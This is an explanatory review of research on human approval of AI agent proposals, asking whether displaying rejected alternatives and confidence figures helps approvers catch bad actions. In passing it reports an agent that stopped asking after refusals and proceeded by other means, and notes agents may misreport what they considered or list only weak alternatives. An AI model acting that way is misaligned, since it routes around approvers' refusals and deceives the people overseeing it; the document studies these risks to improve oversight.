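# Whether showing an AI agent's rejected alternatives improves human approval decisions

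## How people approve an AI agent's proposals

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and work out each step as they go instead of following a script. Developers often make the agent pause for a person's agreement before steps that could do harm, such as deleting data, spending money or sending messages. That person is the approver, and the action, plan or answer awaiting agreement is the proposal. An approver can make a mistake by accepting a bad proposal or rejecting a good one.

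A rejected alternative is an option that the agent considered, or reports having considered, but did not propose. Showing approvers the rejected alternatives and the agent's confidence in each option might help them spot a poor choice, or it might only make the choice look well considered. Few experiments have tested this with agents. Much of the evidence comes from studies of people taking advice from other people or from AI systems that answer a single question.

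In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to free space on a nearly full server. The agent proposes deleting an old backup after rejecting two alternatives, compressing the log files and buying more storage. Only the deletion may be impossible to undo. The agent states 80% confidence that deletion is the best of the three options, 15% for compression and 5% for buying storage. The approver might see all three options and their confidence figures, or just the delete command and a yes/no prompt.

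### When the agent stops and what it shows

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents two situations in which its agent software stops for a person's input. The agent requests permission when it is about to use a tool and no earlier rule has allowed or blocked that use. When a task has several valid approaches, it asks the user a multiple-choice question with two to four options. In the server case, the agent could ask the approver to accept or refuse the deletion, or it could present all three options before settling on one.

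Developers and users decide how readily an agent stops to ask for approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can be set to ask before running any command outside a trusted set, to ask only when it needs to leave its sandbox (a walled-off part of the computer), or never to ask. Proposals also differ in how much they cover. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes a 2026 system for running laboratory experiments in which an Approve/Deny panel shows the samples the agent may touch, the objective, the budget and the method, and one click covers the whole series of runs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds products that ask for approval of plans, file changes and wider permissions, some of which let the approver edit the proposal or attach comments.

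At minimum, an approver sees the proposal. A fuller display may add the agent's reasons, and some systems already record rejected alternatives. *Brain API* (2026) includes a record of a software deployment that lists a rejected variant and the security rule that excluded it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that approval prompts explain whether a less intrusive alternative exists. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) also presents paths the agent did not take, but only after the agent has finished, when the user is interpreting a result rather than authorising an action. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) puts a short confidence label beside each key judgement and treats showing or hiding these labels as a user preference.

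More information about the proposal itself does seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them in breach of a restriction the user had set. In one scenario the user allows the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send a file that it has built from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer worked with one of four displays:

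| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Harmless requests approved (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 | 110 |
| The exact details of the action | 52 | 108 |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 39 | 105 |
| The same facts, assembled into a statement of the consequence | 29 | 103 |

Approvals of unsafe proposals fell much faster than approvals of harmless ones, so the better-informed volunteers were not simply refusing more proposals of every kind. The last drop, from the log to the assembled statement, is small enough to be chance, and with 20 people per display none of the figures is precise. Volunteers saw more information about the proposal and its history, but no display included a rejected alternative.

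It is less clear that showing the agent's reasons helps, at least when the reviewer is a machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that can replace the human approver. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations of its actions. The engineers removed those explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. When they left in both the explanations and the tools' output, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

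### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists have studied a simpler relative of this situation for three decades. In a judge-advisor system, one party advises and another, the judge, alone decides. The set-up goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. In the version that later researchers use most, a trial has three steps:

1. The judge answers a question alone, for instance by estimating the distance between two cities.
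2. The judge sees the advisor's answer.
3. The judge gives a final answer, which may repeat the first one, adopt the advice or fall somewhere between.

The experimenter compares the judge's answers before and after the advice to calculate how far the advice moved the judge, which is called the weight of advice. The experimenter usually also knows the true distance, and so can tell whether the change made the answer more accurate.

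*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) used the same procedure with an AI system as the advisor. Participants made an initial judgement about a pension portfolio, received a recommendation and then made a final choice. Most moved in the recommended direction but still gave considerable weight to their first judgement. People who take advice from another person typically do much the same, and stay closer to their first answer than they should.

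Approving an agent's proposal differs from this procedure in several ways. First, the approver usually has no initial answer. Someone asked to approve deleting a backup has probably not already worked out how to free the space. Researchers therefore have no baseline for measuring the proposal's influence, and the approver has no independent view to compare it with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites earlier findings that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. Judges in the laboratory can be in a similar position. Sniezek and Buckley found that those who had too little information of their own, and had to rely almost completely on their advisors, could become overconfident in the result.

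The approver of a deletion mostly has to say yes or no, whereas a judge can move a quarter of the way towards an advisor's estimate. After a refusal, agents commonly look for another route to the same goal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on by other means, and the practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. In the server case, an agent refused permission to delete the logs might compress them or pay for storage instead, and an approver who has not seen the rejected alternatives would not know which to expect.

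Participants in laboratory studies also receive advice in sessions designed for that purpose, whereas permission requests repeatedly interrupt a user's other work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a developer can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions in a day. Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

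The last difference, which bears most directly on rejected alternatives, is who controls what the judge sees. In a typical experiment the researcher does, and also sets the question, whereas an agent both writes the proposal and decides which other options to mention. It might omit a good option, such as moving the backup to cheaper storage, or list only weak ones that make its proposal look strong. The list may also misrepresent what the agent considered, since agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Applying findings from judge-advisor experiments to agents is therefore an inference, and it is weakest where the agent chooses which options to show.

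### What approvers do in practice

The largest set of figures on real approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It had earlier reported 93%. These rates alone aren't enough to tell whether users are paying attention, which also depends on how many of the requests they should have refused. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 97% of them were harmless, a perfect approver would also approve 97%.

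Anthropic tested whether people would block a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

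People may do somewhat better on their own machines, since the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support its commercial decision to make the automated reviewer the default in Claude Code on several plans from August 14, 2026. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Still, 13.6% is very low for a command meant to look dangerous, and only a large correction would make it reassuring. The published figures do not include how often testers refused ordinary commands, so they measure how much got through but not how well the testers could tell good requests from bad.

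People caught far more in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions and approved 94% of the required ones. Their approval of overreaching actions varied considerably. For example, seven approved a public post about the user's travel, while 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport.

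The gap between 60% and 13.6% is probably due largely to differences in set-up. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions in a session of about 11 minutes, and they should have refused more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command in a series of ordinary ones, which is closer to how an approver would see the request to delete the backup.

Developers' own reports fall between the two pictures. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% said the same. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

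When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible, but a high rejection rate does not mean that they catch the errors. Suppose that 20 of every 100 plans contain a serious mistake. Users who reject 39 plans might stop all 20 flawed ones along with 19 sound ones. If they rejected the same number without regard to quality, they would stop about eight flawed plans and 31 sound ones, and about 12 flawed plans would go ahead.

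Users also reject plans that contain no mistake. A person may turn down the plan to delete the backup because they would rather pay for storage, or because reading it reminded them of something they forgot to mention. The developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), and less often because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Rejecting a plan for the first reason may improve the work considerably, but it is little evidence that the same person would notice a dangerous step in a plan that otherwise suited them.

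Closer inspection can also fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without any obvious sign. Participants checked the work but were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects, because they either ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault or saw evidence of it and misread it.

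## How to tell whether advice gets the right weight

Listing rejected alternatives might change how often approvers say yes, how well they tell good proposals from bad ones, or both. Judge-advisor experiments offer a starting point for calculating these effects separately, though their standard measure suits numerical estimates better than yes-or-no decisions.

### Weight of advice

The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge covers:

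weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a judge first estimates that two cities are 100 km apart, hears 200 km from the advisor and settles on 130 km, the judge has moved 30 km of the 100 km toward the advice, so its weight is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it. Judge-advisor studies typically report a mean weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*.

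An average weight of 0.3 could mean that every judge moved three tenths of the way towards the advice, or that three in ten adopted it outright and the rest ignored it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio is also unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If a judge first estimated 100 km, was advised 101 km and, on reflection, moved to 103 km, the weight would be 3. When the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined and the trial drops out of the data. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* found that people's use of advice varies with its distance from their first estimate, which also makes experiments difficult to compare.

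Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Suppose both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions. Let s be the standard deviation of the judge's errors (roughly, their typical size), t the standard deviation of the advisor's errors, and r the correlation between the two. A judge who gives the advice a weight of w ends up with (1 − w) times their own error plus w times the advisor's. The average squared error of the final answer is then

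(1 − w)²s² + w²t² + 2w(1 − w)rst

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this error smallest:

best weight = (s² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst)

If judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight for the advice is 0.5 unless their errors are perfectly correlated, but the judge gains less as the correlation rises. Averaging the two estimates halves the average squared error when the errors are independent, but removes only a tenth of it when the correlation is 0.8. A judge who gives independent advice a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5 still removes 42% of the squared error, so the usual tendency to underweight advice loses fairly little accuracy when the two are equally accurate.

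Underweighting advice adds much more error when the advisor is more accurate than the judge. Suppose the judge's typical error is 20 km and the advisor's is 10 km, with independent errors. The best weight on the advice is 400/500, or 0.8, which reduces the typical error to 8.9 km. A weight of 0.3 leaves it at 14.3 km. Averaging the two estimates equally gives 11.2 km, which is still worse than the 10 km from adopting the advice outright.

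The best weight on advice is even higher when the judge's and adviser's errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5 it reaches 1, so the judge's own estimate adds nothing. This could matter for agents, since an approver who knows about the server mainly from the agent's description will probably share many of the agent's mistakes.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives 50% as generally the rational weight for advice that is well intentioned and independent of the judge's estimate. The formula shows that this holds only if the judge and advisor are also about equally accurate. The formula can also be used to calculate, from the weight a judge gives advice, how accurate the judge implicitly takes the advisor to be. When their errors are independent, a weight of 30% makes sense only if the advice is about 0.43 times as precise as the judge's own estimate, where precision is one divided by the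 variance.

The average weight is still not a good test of whether a judge weights advice accurately, because accuracy depends on the weight given in each case. A judge who fully adopts every bad piece of advice and ignores every good one could average exactly 0.5. The formula also assumes that the advisor has no systematic bias, which may not be true when an agent chooses what to mention.

### When to approve

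When an approver makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to let an agent delete a backup, the question of how much weight to give advice becomes how sure the approver should be before saying yes.

Let p be the probability that the proposal is good, B the gain from passing a good proposal and L the loss from passing a bad one, both compared with rejecting it. Approving is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, and rejecting is worth nothing. The approver should therefore say yes when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

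approve if p > L / (B + L)

If deleting a redundant backup saves an hour of work, and deleting one that someone needs wastes 19 hours, the approver should be more than 95% sure that the backup is redundant. If the loss is 99 hours, the threshold rises to 99%. Undoing a mistake in compressing the log files might take about as long as the job saves, so 50% is enough. An approver who is 80% sure should approve only when the loss is less than four times the gain.

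The rule already includes the benefit B that the approver gives up by rejecting a good proposal, but it assumes that nothing useful happens after a refusal. If refusing the deletion leads the agent to compress the logs instead, and this is worth V on average, the approver should approve only when p exceeds (L + V) / (B + L). With a gain of 1, a loss of 19 and an alternative worth 0.5, the threshold rises from 95% to 97.5%. Learning about a rejected alternative can therefore change the right decision even if it reveals nothing new about the proposal.

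### Discrimination and threshold

Experimenters can see what people approve, but not how sure they are or what they think is at stake. Signal detection theory offers a way to infer these from the approvals. It assumes that each proposal makes a more or less favourable impression on the approver, who says yes to anything above a cut-off. Good proposals make a better impression on average than bad ones, but the two overlap, so raising the cut-off means approving fewer bad proposals but rejecting more good ones.

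The hit rate is the share of good proposals that the approver accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of bad proposals that the approver accepts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the same labels for following right and wrong AI advice. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad proposals, measured in standard deviations. The quantity c gives the position of the approval threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, sets out the usual formulas:

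d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who approves 84% of good proposals and 16% of bad ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Someone who approves both kinds at the same rate, whether 10% or 90%, has a d′ of 0. c is positive for strict approvers and negative for lenient ones.

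A display can lower the false-alarm rate by making people reject everything, so Hossain and colleagues reported approvals of harmless requests alongside approvals of unsafe ones. Applying the formulas to their pooled counts gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about −0.75 for the short description, and a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.19 for the assembled statement of the consequence. Volunteers who saw the statement of the consequence were therefore better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, and also more inclined to reject both. A reader who looked only at approvals of unsafe requests would have attributed the whole improvement to better discrimination.

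The threshold can also move without any gain in discrimination. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, while others had AI help that was right 70% of the time. All three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to report a theme than people working alone did. The shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Yet neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. A fourth group with AI help explored the evidence without a recommendation and had a threshold close to that of people working alone. The threshold in this study was for reporting a theme, not for accepting advice, so the finding applies to approvers only by analogy.

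### Two displays that stop the same number of bad proposals

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them bad. With a plain prompt, approvers stop 20 of the bad ones and wrongly reject 38 good ones. A developer then tries two fuller displays, one alarming and one informative, and approvers stop 35 bad proposals with each. The alarming display makes every proposal look riskier, so approvers become stricter but no better at telling good from bad. The informative display shows information that distinguishes the bad proposals.

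| | Bad proposals stopped (of 50) | Good proposals rejected (of 950) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20 | 38 | 932 | 1.5 |
| Alarming display | 35 | 157 | 828 | 1.5 |
| Informative display | 35 | 38 | 947 | 2.3 |

The two fuller displays stop the same number of bad proposals, so you can't compare them by that count alone. Their value depends on how much harm the mistakes do. The next table counts a gain of 1 for each good proposal approved and a loss of L for each bad one approved.

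| Loss per bad proposal (L) | Approve everything | Plain prompt | Alarming display | Informative display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 882 | 778 | 897 |
| 5 | 700 | 762 | 718 | 837 |
| 20 | −50 | 312 | 493 | 612 |
| 100 | −4,050 | −2,088 | −707 | −588 |

The informative display beats the alarming one by 119 in every row, because approvers pass 119 more good proposals with it. The alarming display improves on the plain prompt only when L is above about 8. When L is 1, the best policy is to approve everything without looking. When L is 100, every option in the row is worse than rejecting everything, which would be worth 0.

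The results in the last row are so poor because these approvers keep thresholds suited to smaller losses. Before an approver looks at a proposal, the odds that it is good are 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. The approval rule requires odds better than L to B, which here is 100 to 1. The approver therefore needs evidence that multiplies the starting odds by more than five.

If approvers required that much evidence but could tell good proposals from bad only as well as they did with the plain prompt, they would approve about 36% of the good ones and one or two of the bad ones, for a total of about 180. If they could tell them apart as well as they did with the informative display, they could approve about 66% of the good ones at a similar risk, for a total of about 470. Better discrimination helps at both levels of strictness, but an approver who doesn't know the stakes will lose much of the benefit.

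These totals leave out the approver's time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 38.6 seconds with the exact details, the restriction and the log. Over 1,000 proposals, that difference would add up to about six hours.

Rare errors also make discrimination hard to measure. With only 50 bad requests, an estimate that approvers stop 70% of them has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Experimenters can avoid this by making half the requests bad, as Hossain and colleagues did, but participants who see that many may become stricter than they would be at work.

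### Why accuracy misleads

The share of correct decisions is the most popular summary measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed. In the invented case, however, approving everything scores higher on this measure (95%) than using the informative display (94.7%).

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) derive the general condition in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If an AI system is right in a fraction *a* of cases, a person who accepts less than 2*a* − 1 of its recommendations will be less accurate than the system alone, no matter how well they choose. For example, when 95% of proposals are good, anyone who rejects more than 10% of all proposals lowers accuracy. That might still be right if bad proposals do enough harm, but accuracy counts approving a bad proposal and rejecting a good one as equally serious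 mistakes.

Equal accuracy can also come from opposite behaviour. In another of their examples, the AI system is right 70% of the time, and people who cannot tell which recommendations are right accept half of them, so they decide correctly 50% of the time. One intervention cuts acceptance to 30%, and people now override every wrong recommendation along with many right ones. A second raises acceptance to 90%, and people now accept every wrong recommendation and override only right ones. Accuracy is 60% in both cases. The first intervention would be far better for catching dangerous commands, because the second would catch none.

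Scores for "appropriate reliance" can have the same weakness. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a common definition: agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. If most advice is right, people can raise this score by agreeing more often with all of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the change in people's tendency to follow advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that explanations helped them tell the two apart.

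### Separate scores for right and wrong advice

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses two measures instead of a single score. Participants answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, as in a judge-advisor experiment. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the advice is wrong. A perfect participant would score 100% on both.

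Cases in which the AI's advice matches the participant's first answer do not count, because no one can tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Simpler measures of overreliance include these cases, so they may also count mistakes that people would have made without the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the advice switched to it in 29.6% of the cases where it would have corrected them, and kept their own answer in 71.9% of the cases where it would have misled them. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

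That reading is too generous, because a group that held firm 71.9% of the time gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which it accepted right advice. People who seldom change their minds will score well on self-reliance even if they can't tell wrong advice from right.

A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice about 31% of the time. This gap of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 in the first group, hints that they were better at telling right advice from wrong. The evidence is thin, because the increase in switching to right advice was only just significant and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

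The two measures are therefore most useful together, and signal detection theory provides a way to combine them. Berger and colleagues applied it to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which is a strict threshold. Because this d′ covers only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed, it is not comparable with the much higher values for permission requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

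The remedy depends on whether the problem is people's threshold for accepting advice or their discrimination between good and bad advice. In one of the ten datasets, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, compared with 51% for unaided people. Berger and colleagues calculate that people could have improved a great deal on this task just by accepting more advice. In another dataset, which involved judging the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their threshold was already close to neutral, and large gains would have required better discrimination.

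Schemmer's measures require people to answer before they see the advice, which approvers normally don't do. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants do this. An experimenter could ask approvers how they would free space on the server before showing them the agent's proposal, but this would change the decision under study. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may then anchor on their own first guess. The measures also weight a harmless mistake the same as a lost backup.

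### Splitting the loss

Judging reliance by whether the advice turned out right can also penalize sensible decisions. A person who approves a proposal with a 99% chance of being good has probably made a sensible decision, even if it goes wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with what an ideal decision-maker could have expected to achieve with the same information. They measure results in payoffs, so a lost backup can count as worse than a wasted hour.

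The ideal decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the likelier one. The baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is higher. A constrained ideal decision-maker must side with the AI exactly as often as the real person did when the two answers differed, but chooses the best cases for doing so. Its score lies between the real person's and the unconstrained ideal decision-maker's.

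Suppose the baseline is 70 points, the ideal decision-maker scores 90, the constrained one scores 86 and the real person scores 74. Combining the two answers could add at most 20 points. The person loses 4 of them by siding with the AI too often or too rarely, which is a reliance loss of 20%. The person loses another 12 by siding with the AI in the wrong cases, which is a discrimination loss of 60%. The remaining 4 points are the person's gain over the baseline.

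Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, which used questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test, the researchers had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people sided with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from siding with the AI on the wrong questions, so advising people to be more sceptical in general would have helped little.

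In the second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from having both the AI's and the participant's answers. Such an experiment can hardly show whether a display helps people correct an AI system.

In the third study, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it straight away. The reanalysis found that answering first reduced the reliance loss but slightly increased the discrimination loss.

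The size of the discrimination loss depends on how well anyone could have done, which is hard to estimate. When every case is different, as with written reviews, each has only one recorded outcome. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats those outcomes as knowable in advance, so it may count some bad luck as poor discrimination. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases together, which gives a more conservative estimate. The framework also does not show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

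The harder limitation for agents that show rejected alternatives is that the framework allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's. An approver with no prior answer might see the full list, refuse the deletion and ask for compression instead. To score that decision, an experimenter would need to know the value of each option on the list, including those the agent rejected and nobody carried out.

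## What a rejected alternative can tell the approver

If an agent proposes deleting log files and shows that it rejected compressing them, the approver can ask for compression instead. This is the main argument for showing rejected alternatives, and it holds only if several conditions are met.

### The case, premise by premise

For the list to improve a decision:

1. An option better than the proposal exists.
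2. The agent lists it.
3. The approver recognises that it is better.
4. The approver would not have thought of it without the list.
5. The gain exceeds the cost of reading the list and of any mistaken switches it causes.

The list's average value per proposal is e·l·r·u·G − m·H − T. Here e is the probability that a better option exists, l the probability that the agent then lists it, r the probability that the approver recognises it once listed, and u the probability that this approver would otherwise have missed it. G is the average gain from switching to that option. The probability that the list leads the approver to drop a proposal that was already the best option is m, and H is the average loss when that happens. T is the value of the time spent reading the list.

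value of the list = (e × l × r × u × G) − (m × H) − T

In the server example, deleting a redundant backup saves one hour, and deleting one that someone needs wastes 19 hours. If compressing the logs would save half an hour either way, deletion is half an hour better than compression when the backup is redundant and 19.5 hours worse when someone needs it.

Suppose that people still need 2% of the backups the agent proposes to delete. Always approving is then worth 0.6 hours on average and always asking for compression 0.5 hours, so approving by default is reasonable. Suppose also that the agent lists compression 80% of the time, that half of the approvers who see it realise it is the right choice for a backup still in use, and that three quarters of those would otherwise have approved the deletion. The list then prevents a bad deletion in 0.6% of cases. If it also leads approvers to give up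 a harmless deletion 5% of the time and takes 2.3 minutes to read, the result is as follows.

| | Minutes per proposal |
|---|---|
| Gain from preventing bad deletions | +7.0 |
| Loss from giving up harmless deletions | −1.5 |
| Reading time | −2.3 |
| Net value of the list | +3.2 |

The inputs are invented, except for the reading time, which comes from an experiment described below. They still show how easily the net benefit could disappear. Because the four probabilities are multiplied together, halving any one of them cuts the gain to 3.5 minutes, which is less than the 3.8 minutes lost by showing the alternative.

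The stakes matter even more. If the better option saved 30 minutes instead of 19.5 hours, a 0.6% chance of finding it would save about 11 seconds on average, and few people can compare three options in that time. An approver who spent an extra 2.3 minutes on each of 100 routine prompts would lose almost four hours. Alternatives should therefore be listed only for a few consequential proposals, if at all.

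An approver who already knows that a colleague needs the backup will refuse the deletion whether or not the screen shows alternatives. In that case, it would be wrong to credit the list with preventing the loss, though it may still save time by showing what the agent could do instead.

### Options that fit the request but not the user

An agent might reject the best option because it made a mistake, and better agents should make fewer mistakes. It might also do so because it lacks a fact that only the user knows. *Agentic Path Maps* gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine. The teacher reviews the agent's steps, confirms that its price matches the website and tells it to buy. The teacher owes a surcharge on arrival because the agent had assumed all the children lived in the state.

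The price was valid for the task because it met every condition in the request, but it was not valid for this user. The teacher had mentioned the children's ages, expecting them to affect the price, but had no reason to mention where the children lived. Careful checking didn't help either, because the price really was on the website. If the teacher had seen a second price for out-of-state visitors, they would have learned both that residency mattered and what to do about it.

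The same can happen on the server. An agent might establish that the backup is two years old, that a newer one exists and that no program has opened the old one in months, but it can't find out that an auditor phoned yesterday to ask for it. Deleting the old backup is a valid way to free space, and a more capable agent with the same information might well propose it too.

An approver who knows something relevant that the agent doesn't can improve on the agent's ranking of the options, even if the agent is far more capable. Approvers who know no more than the agent have much less to gain from seeing the rejected alternatives. If the agent is also the better judge, they will usually do best to accept its ranking.

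Suppose the agent gives deletion an 80% chance of being the best option, compression 15% and buying storage 5%, and these figures fairly reflect everything it knows. The approver also remembers the auditor's call. Assume such a call is ten times as likely if one of the other options is best as it is if deletion is best. Dividing deletion's 80 by ten leaves weights of 8, 15 and 5, or probabilities of about 29%, 54% and 18%, so compression is now the most likely to be best. If the screen had shown only the deletion command, the approver could have worked out that deletion was doubtful, but not that compression was available.

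This argument is much weaker when a task has the same right answer for every user. Showing someone two candidate answers to a factual question therefore tests something different from showing them two ways to free space. *Agentic Path Maps* makes a similar distinction. It recommends displaying alternatives for high-stakes tasks with many criteria that depend on the user's circumstances, and using other approaches when only one output is valid or a mismatch would do little harm.

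### One analysis or several

*Agentic Path Maps* also reports the most direct experiment on showing people what an agent could have done differently. The experiment used data analysis, where an analyst chooses which variables to control for and which statistical model to fit. Different defensible choices can lead to different results.

The researchers recruited 48 people, largely through their university, who knew some statistics but not enough to produce a range of analyses themselves. Participants considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine analyses, designed by human experts and carried out by a data analysis agent, with results ranging from negative to positive.

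Participants marked the most likely answer on a scale, along with a range of plausible ones. They then reviewed the results and answered again with the results hidden. For one question they saw a single analysis, which was always the lowest or highest of the nine. For the other they saw either three analyses (the lowest, the median and the highest) or all nine. The display showed the results side by side above a grid of the choices behind each one, and participants could click any choice to read the reasons for it.

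| Measure | Change with several analyses | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Distance of final answer from the median result (standard scores) | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
| Width of the participant's own range (share of the scale) | +0.02 | −0.02 to +0.05 |
| Review time (seconds) | +138 | +103 to +173 |
| Mental load from the difficulty of the material (1–9) | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 |
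| Mental load from the way it was presented (1–9) | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
| Mental effort useful for learning (1–9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

People who saw several analyses gave much less weight to the extremes and ended closer to the middle. They also took longer and found the task harder, but about two thirds still preferred the fuller display.

Part of the 0.28 fall comes from how the researchers measured it. Suppose someone starts at 0, the highest of three results is 10 and the median is 4. A person who sees only the highest result and adopts it gives it a weight of 1. A person who sees all three and adopts the median is counted as giving the highest result a weight of 0.4, because 4 is four tenths of the way from 0 to 10. The second person has a more representative answer, but may have thought no harder about the analyses than the first. The researchers also excluded weights below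 −0.5 or above 1.5, which they had not planned when they registered the study.

More surprisingly, participants hardly widened their own ranges, even though they had just seen defensible methods give conflicting results about the direction of the effect. Some said they had become more uncertain, but others settled on the median or searched for the one correct analysis. One picked the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs. An approver who reads a list of alternatives that way could easily reject a good proposal for one that better fits their beliefs.

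Showing nine analyses instead of three brought little further gain. The weight on extreme results fell by another 0.08, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.10. Only 24 people saw each version, so the experiment could have missed a useful difference. Three options are still the more sensible default, since nine give the approver more to read without a clear benefit.

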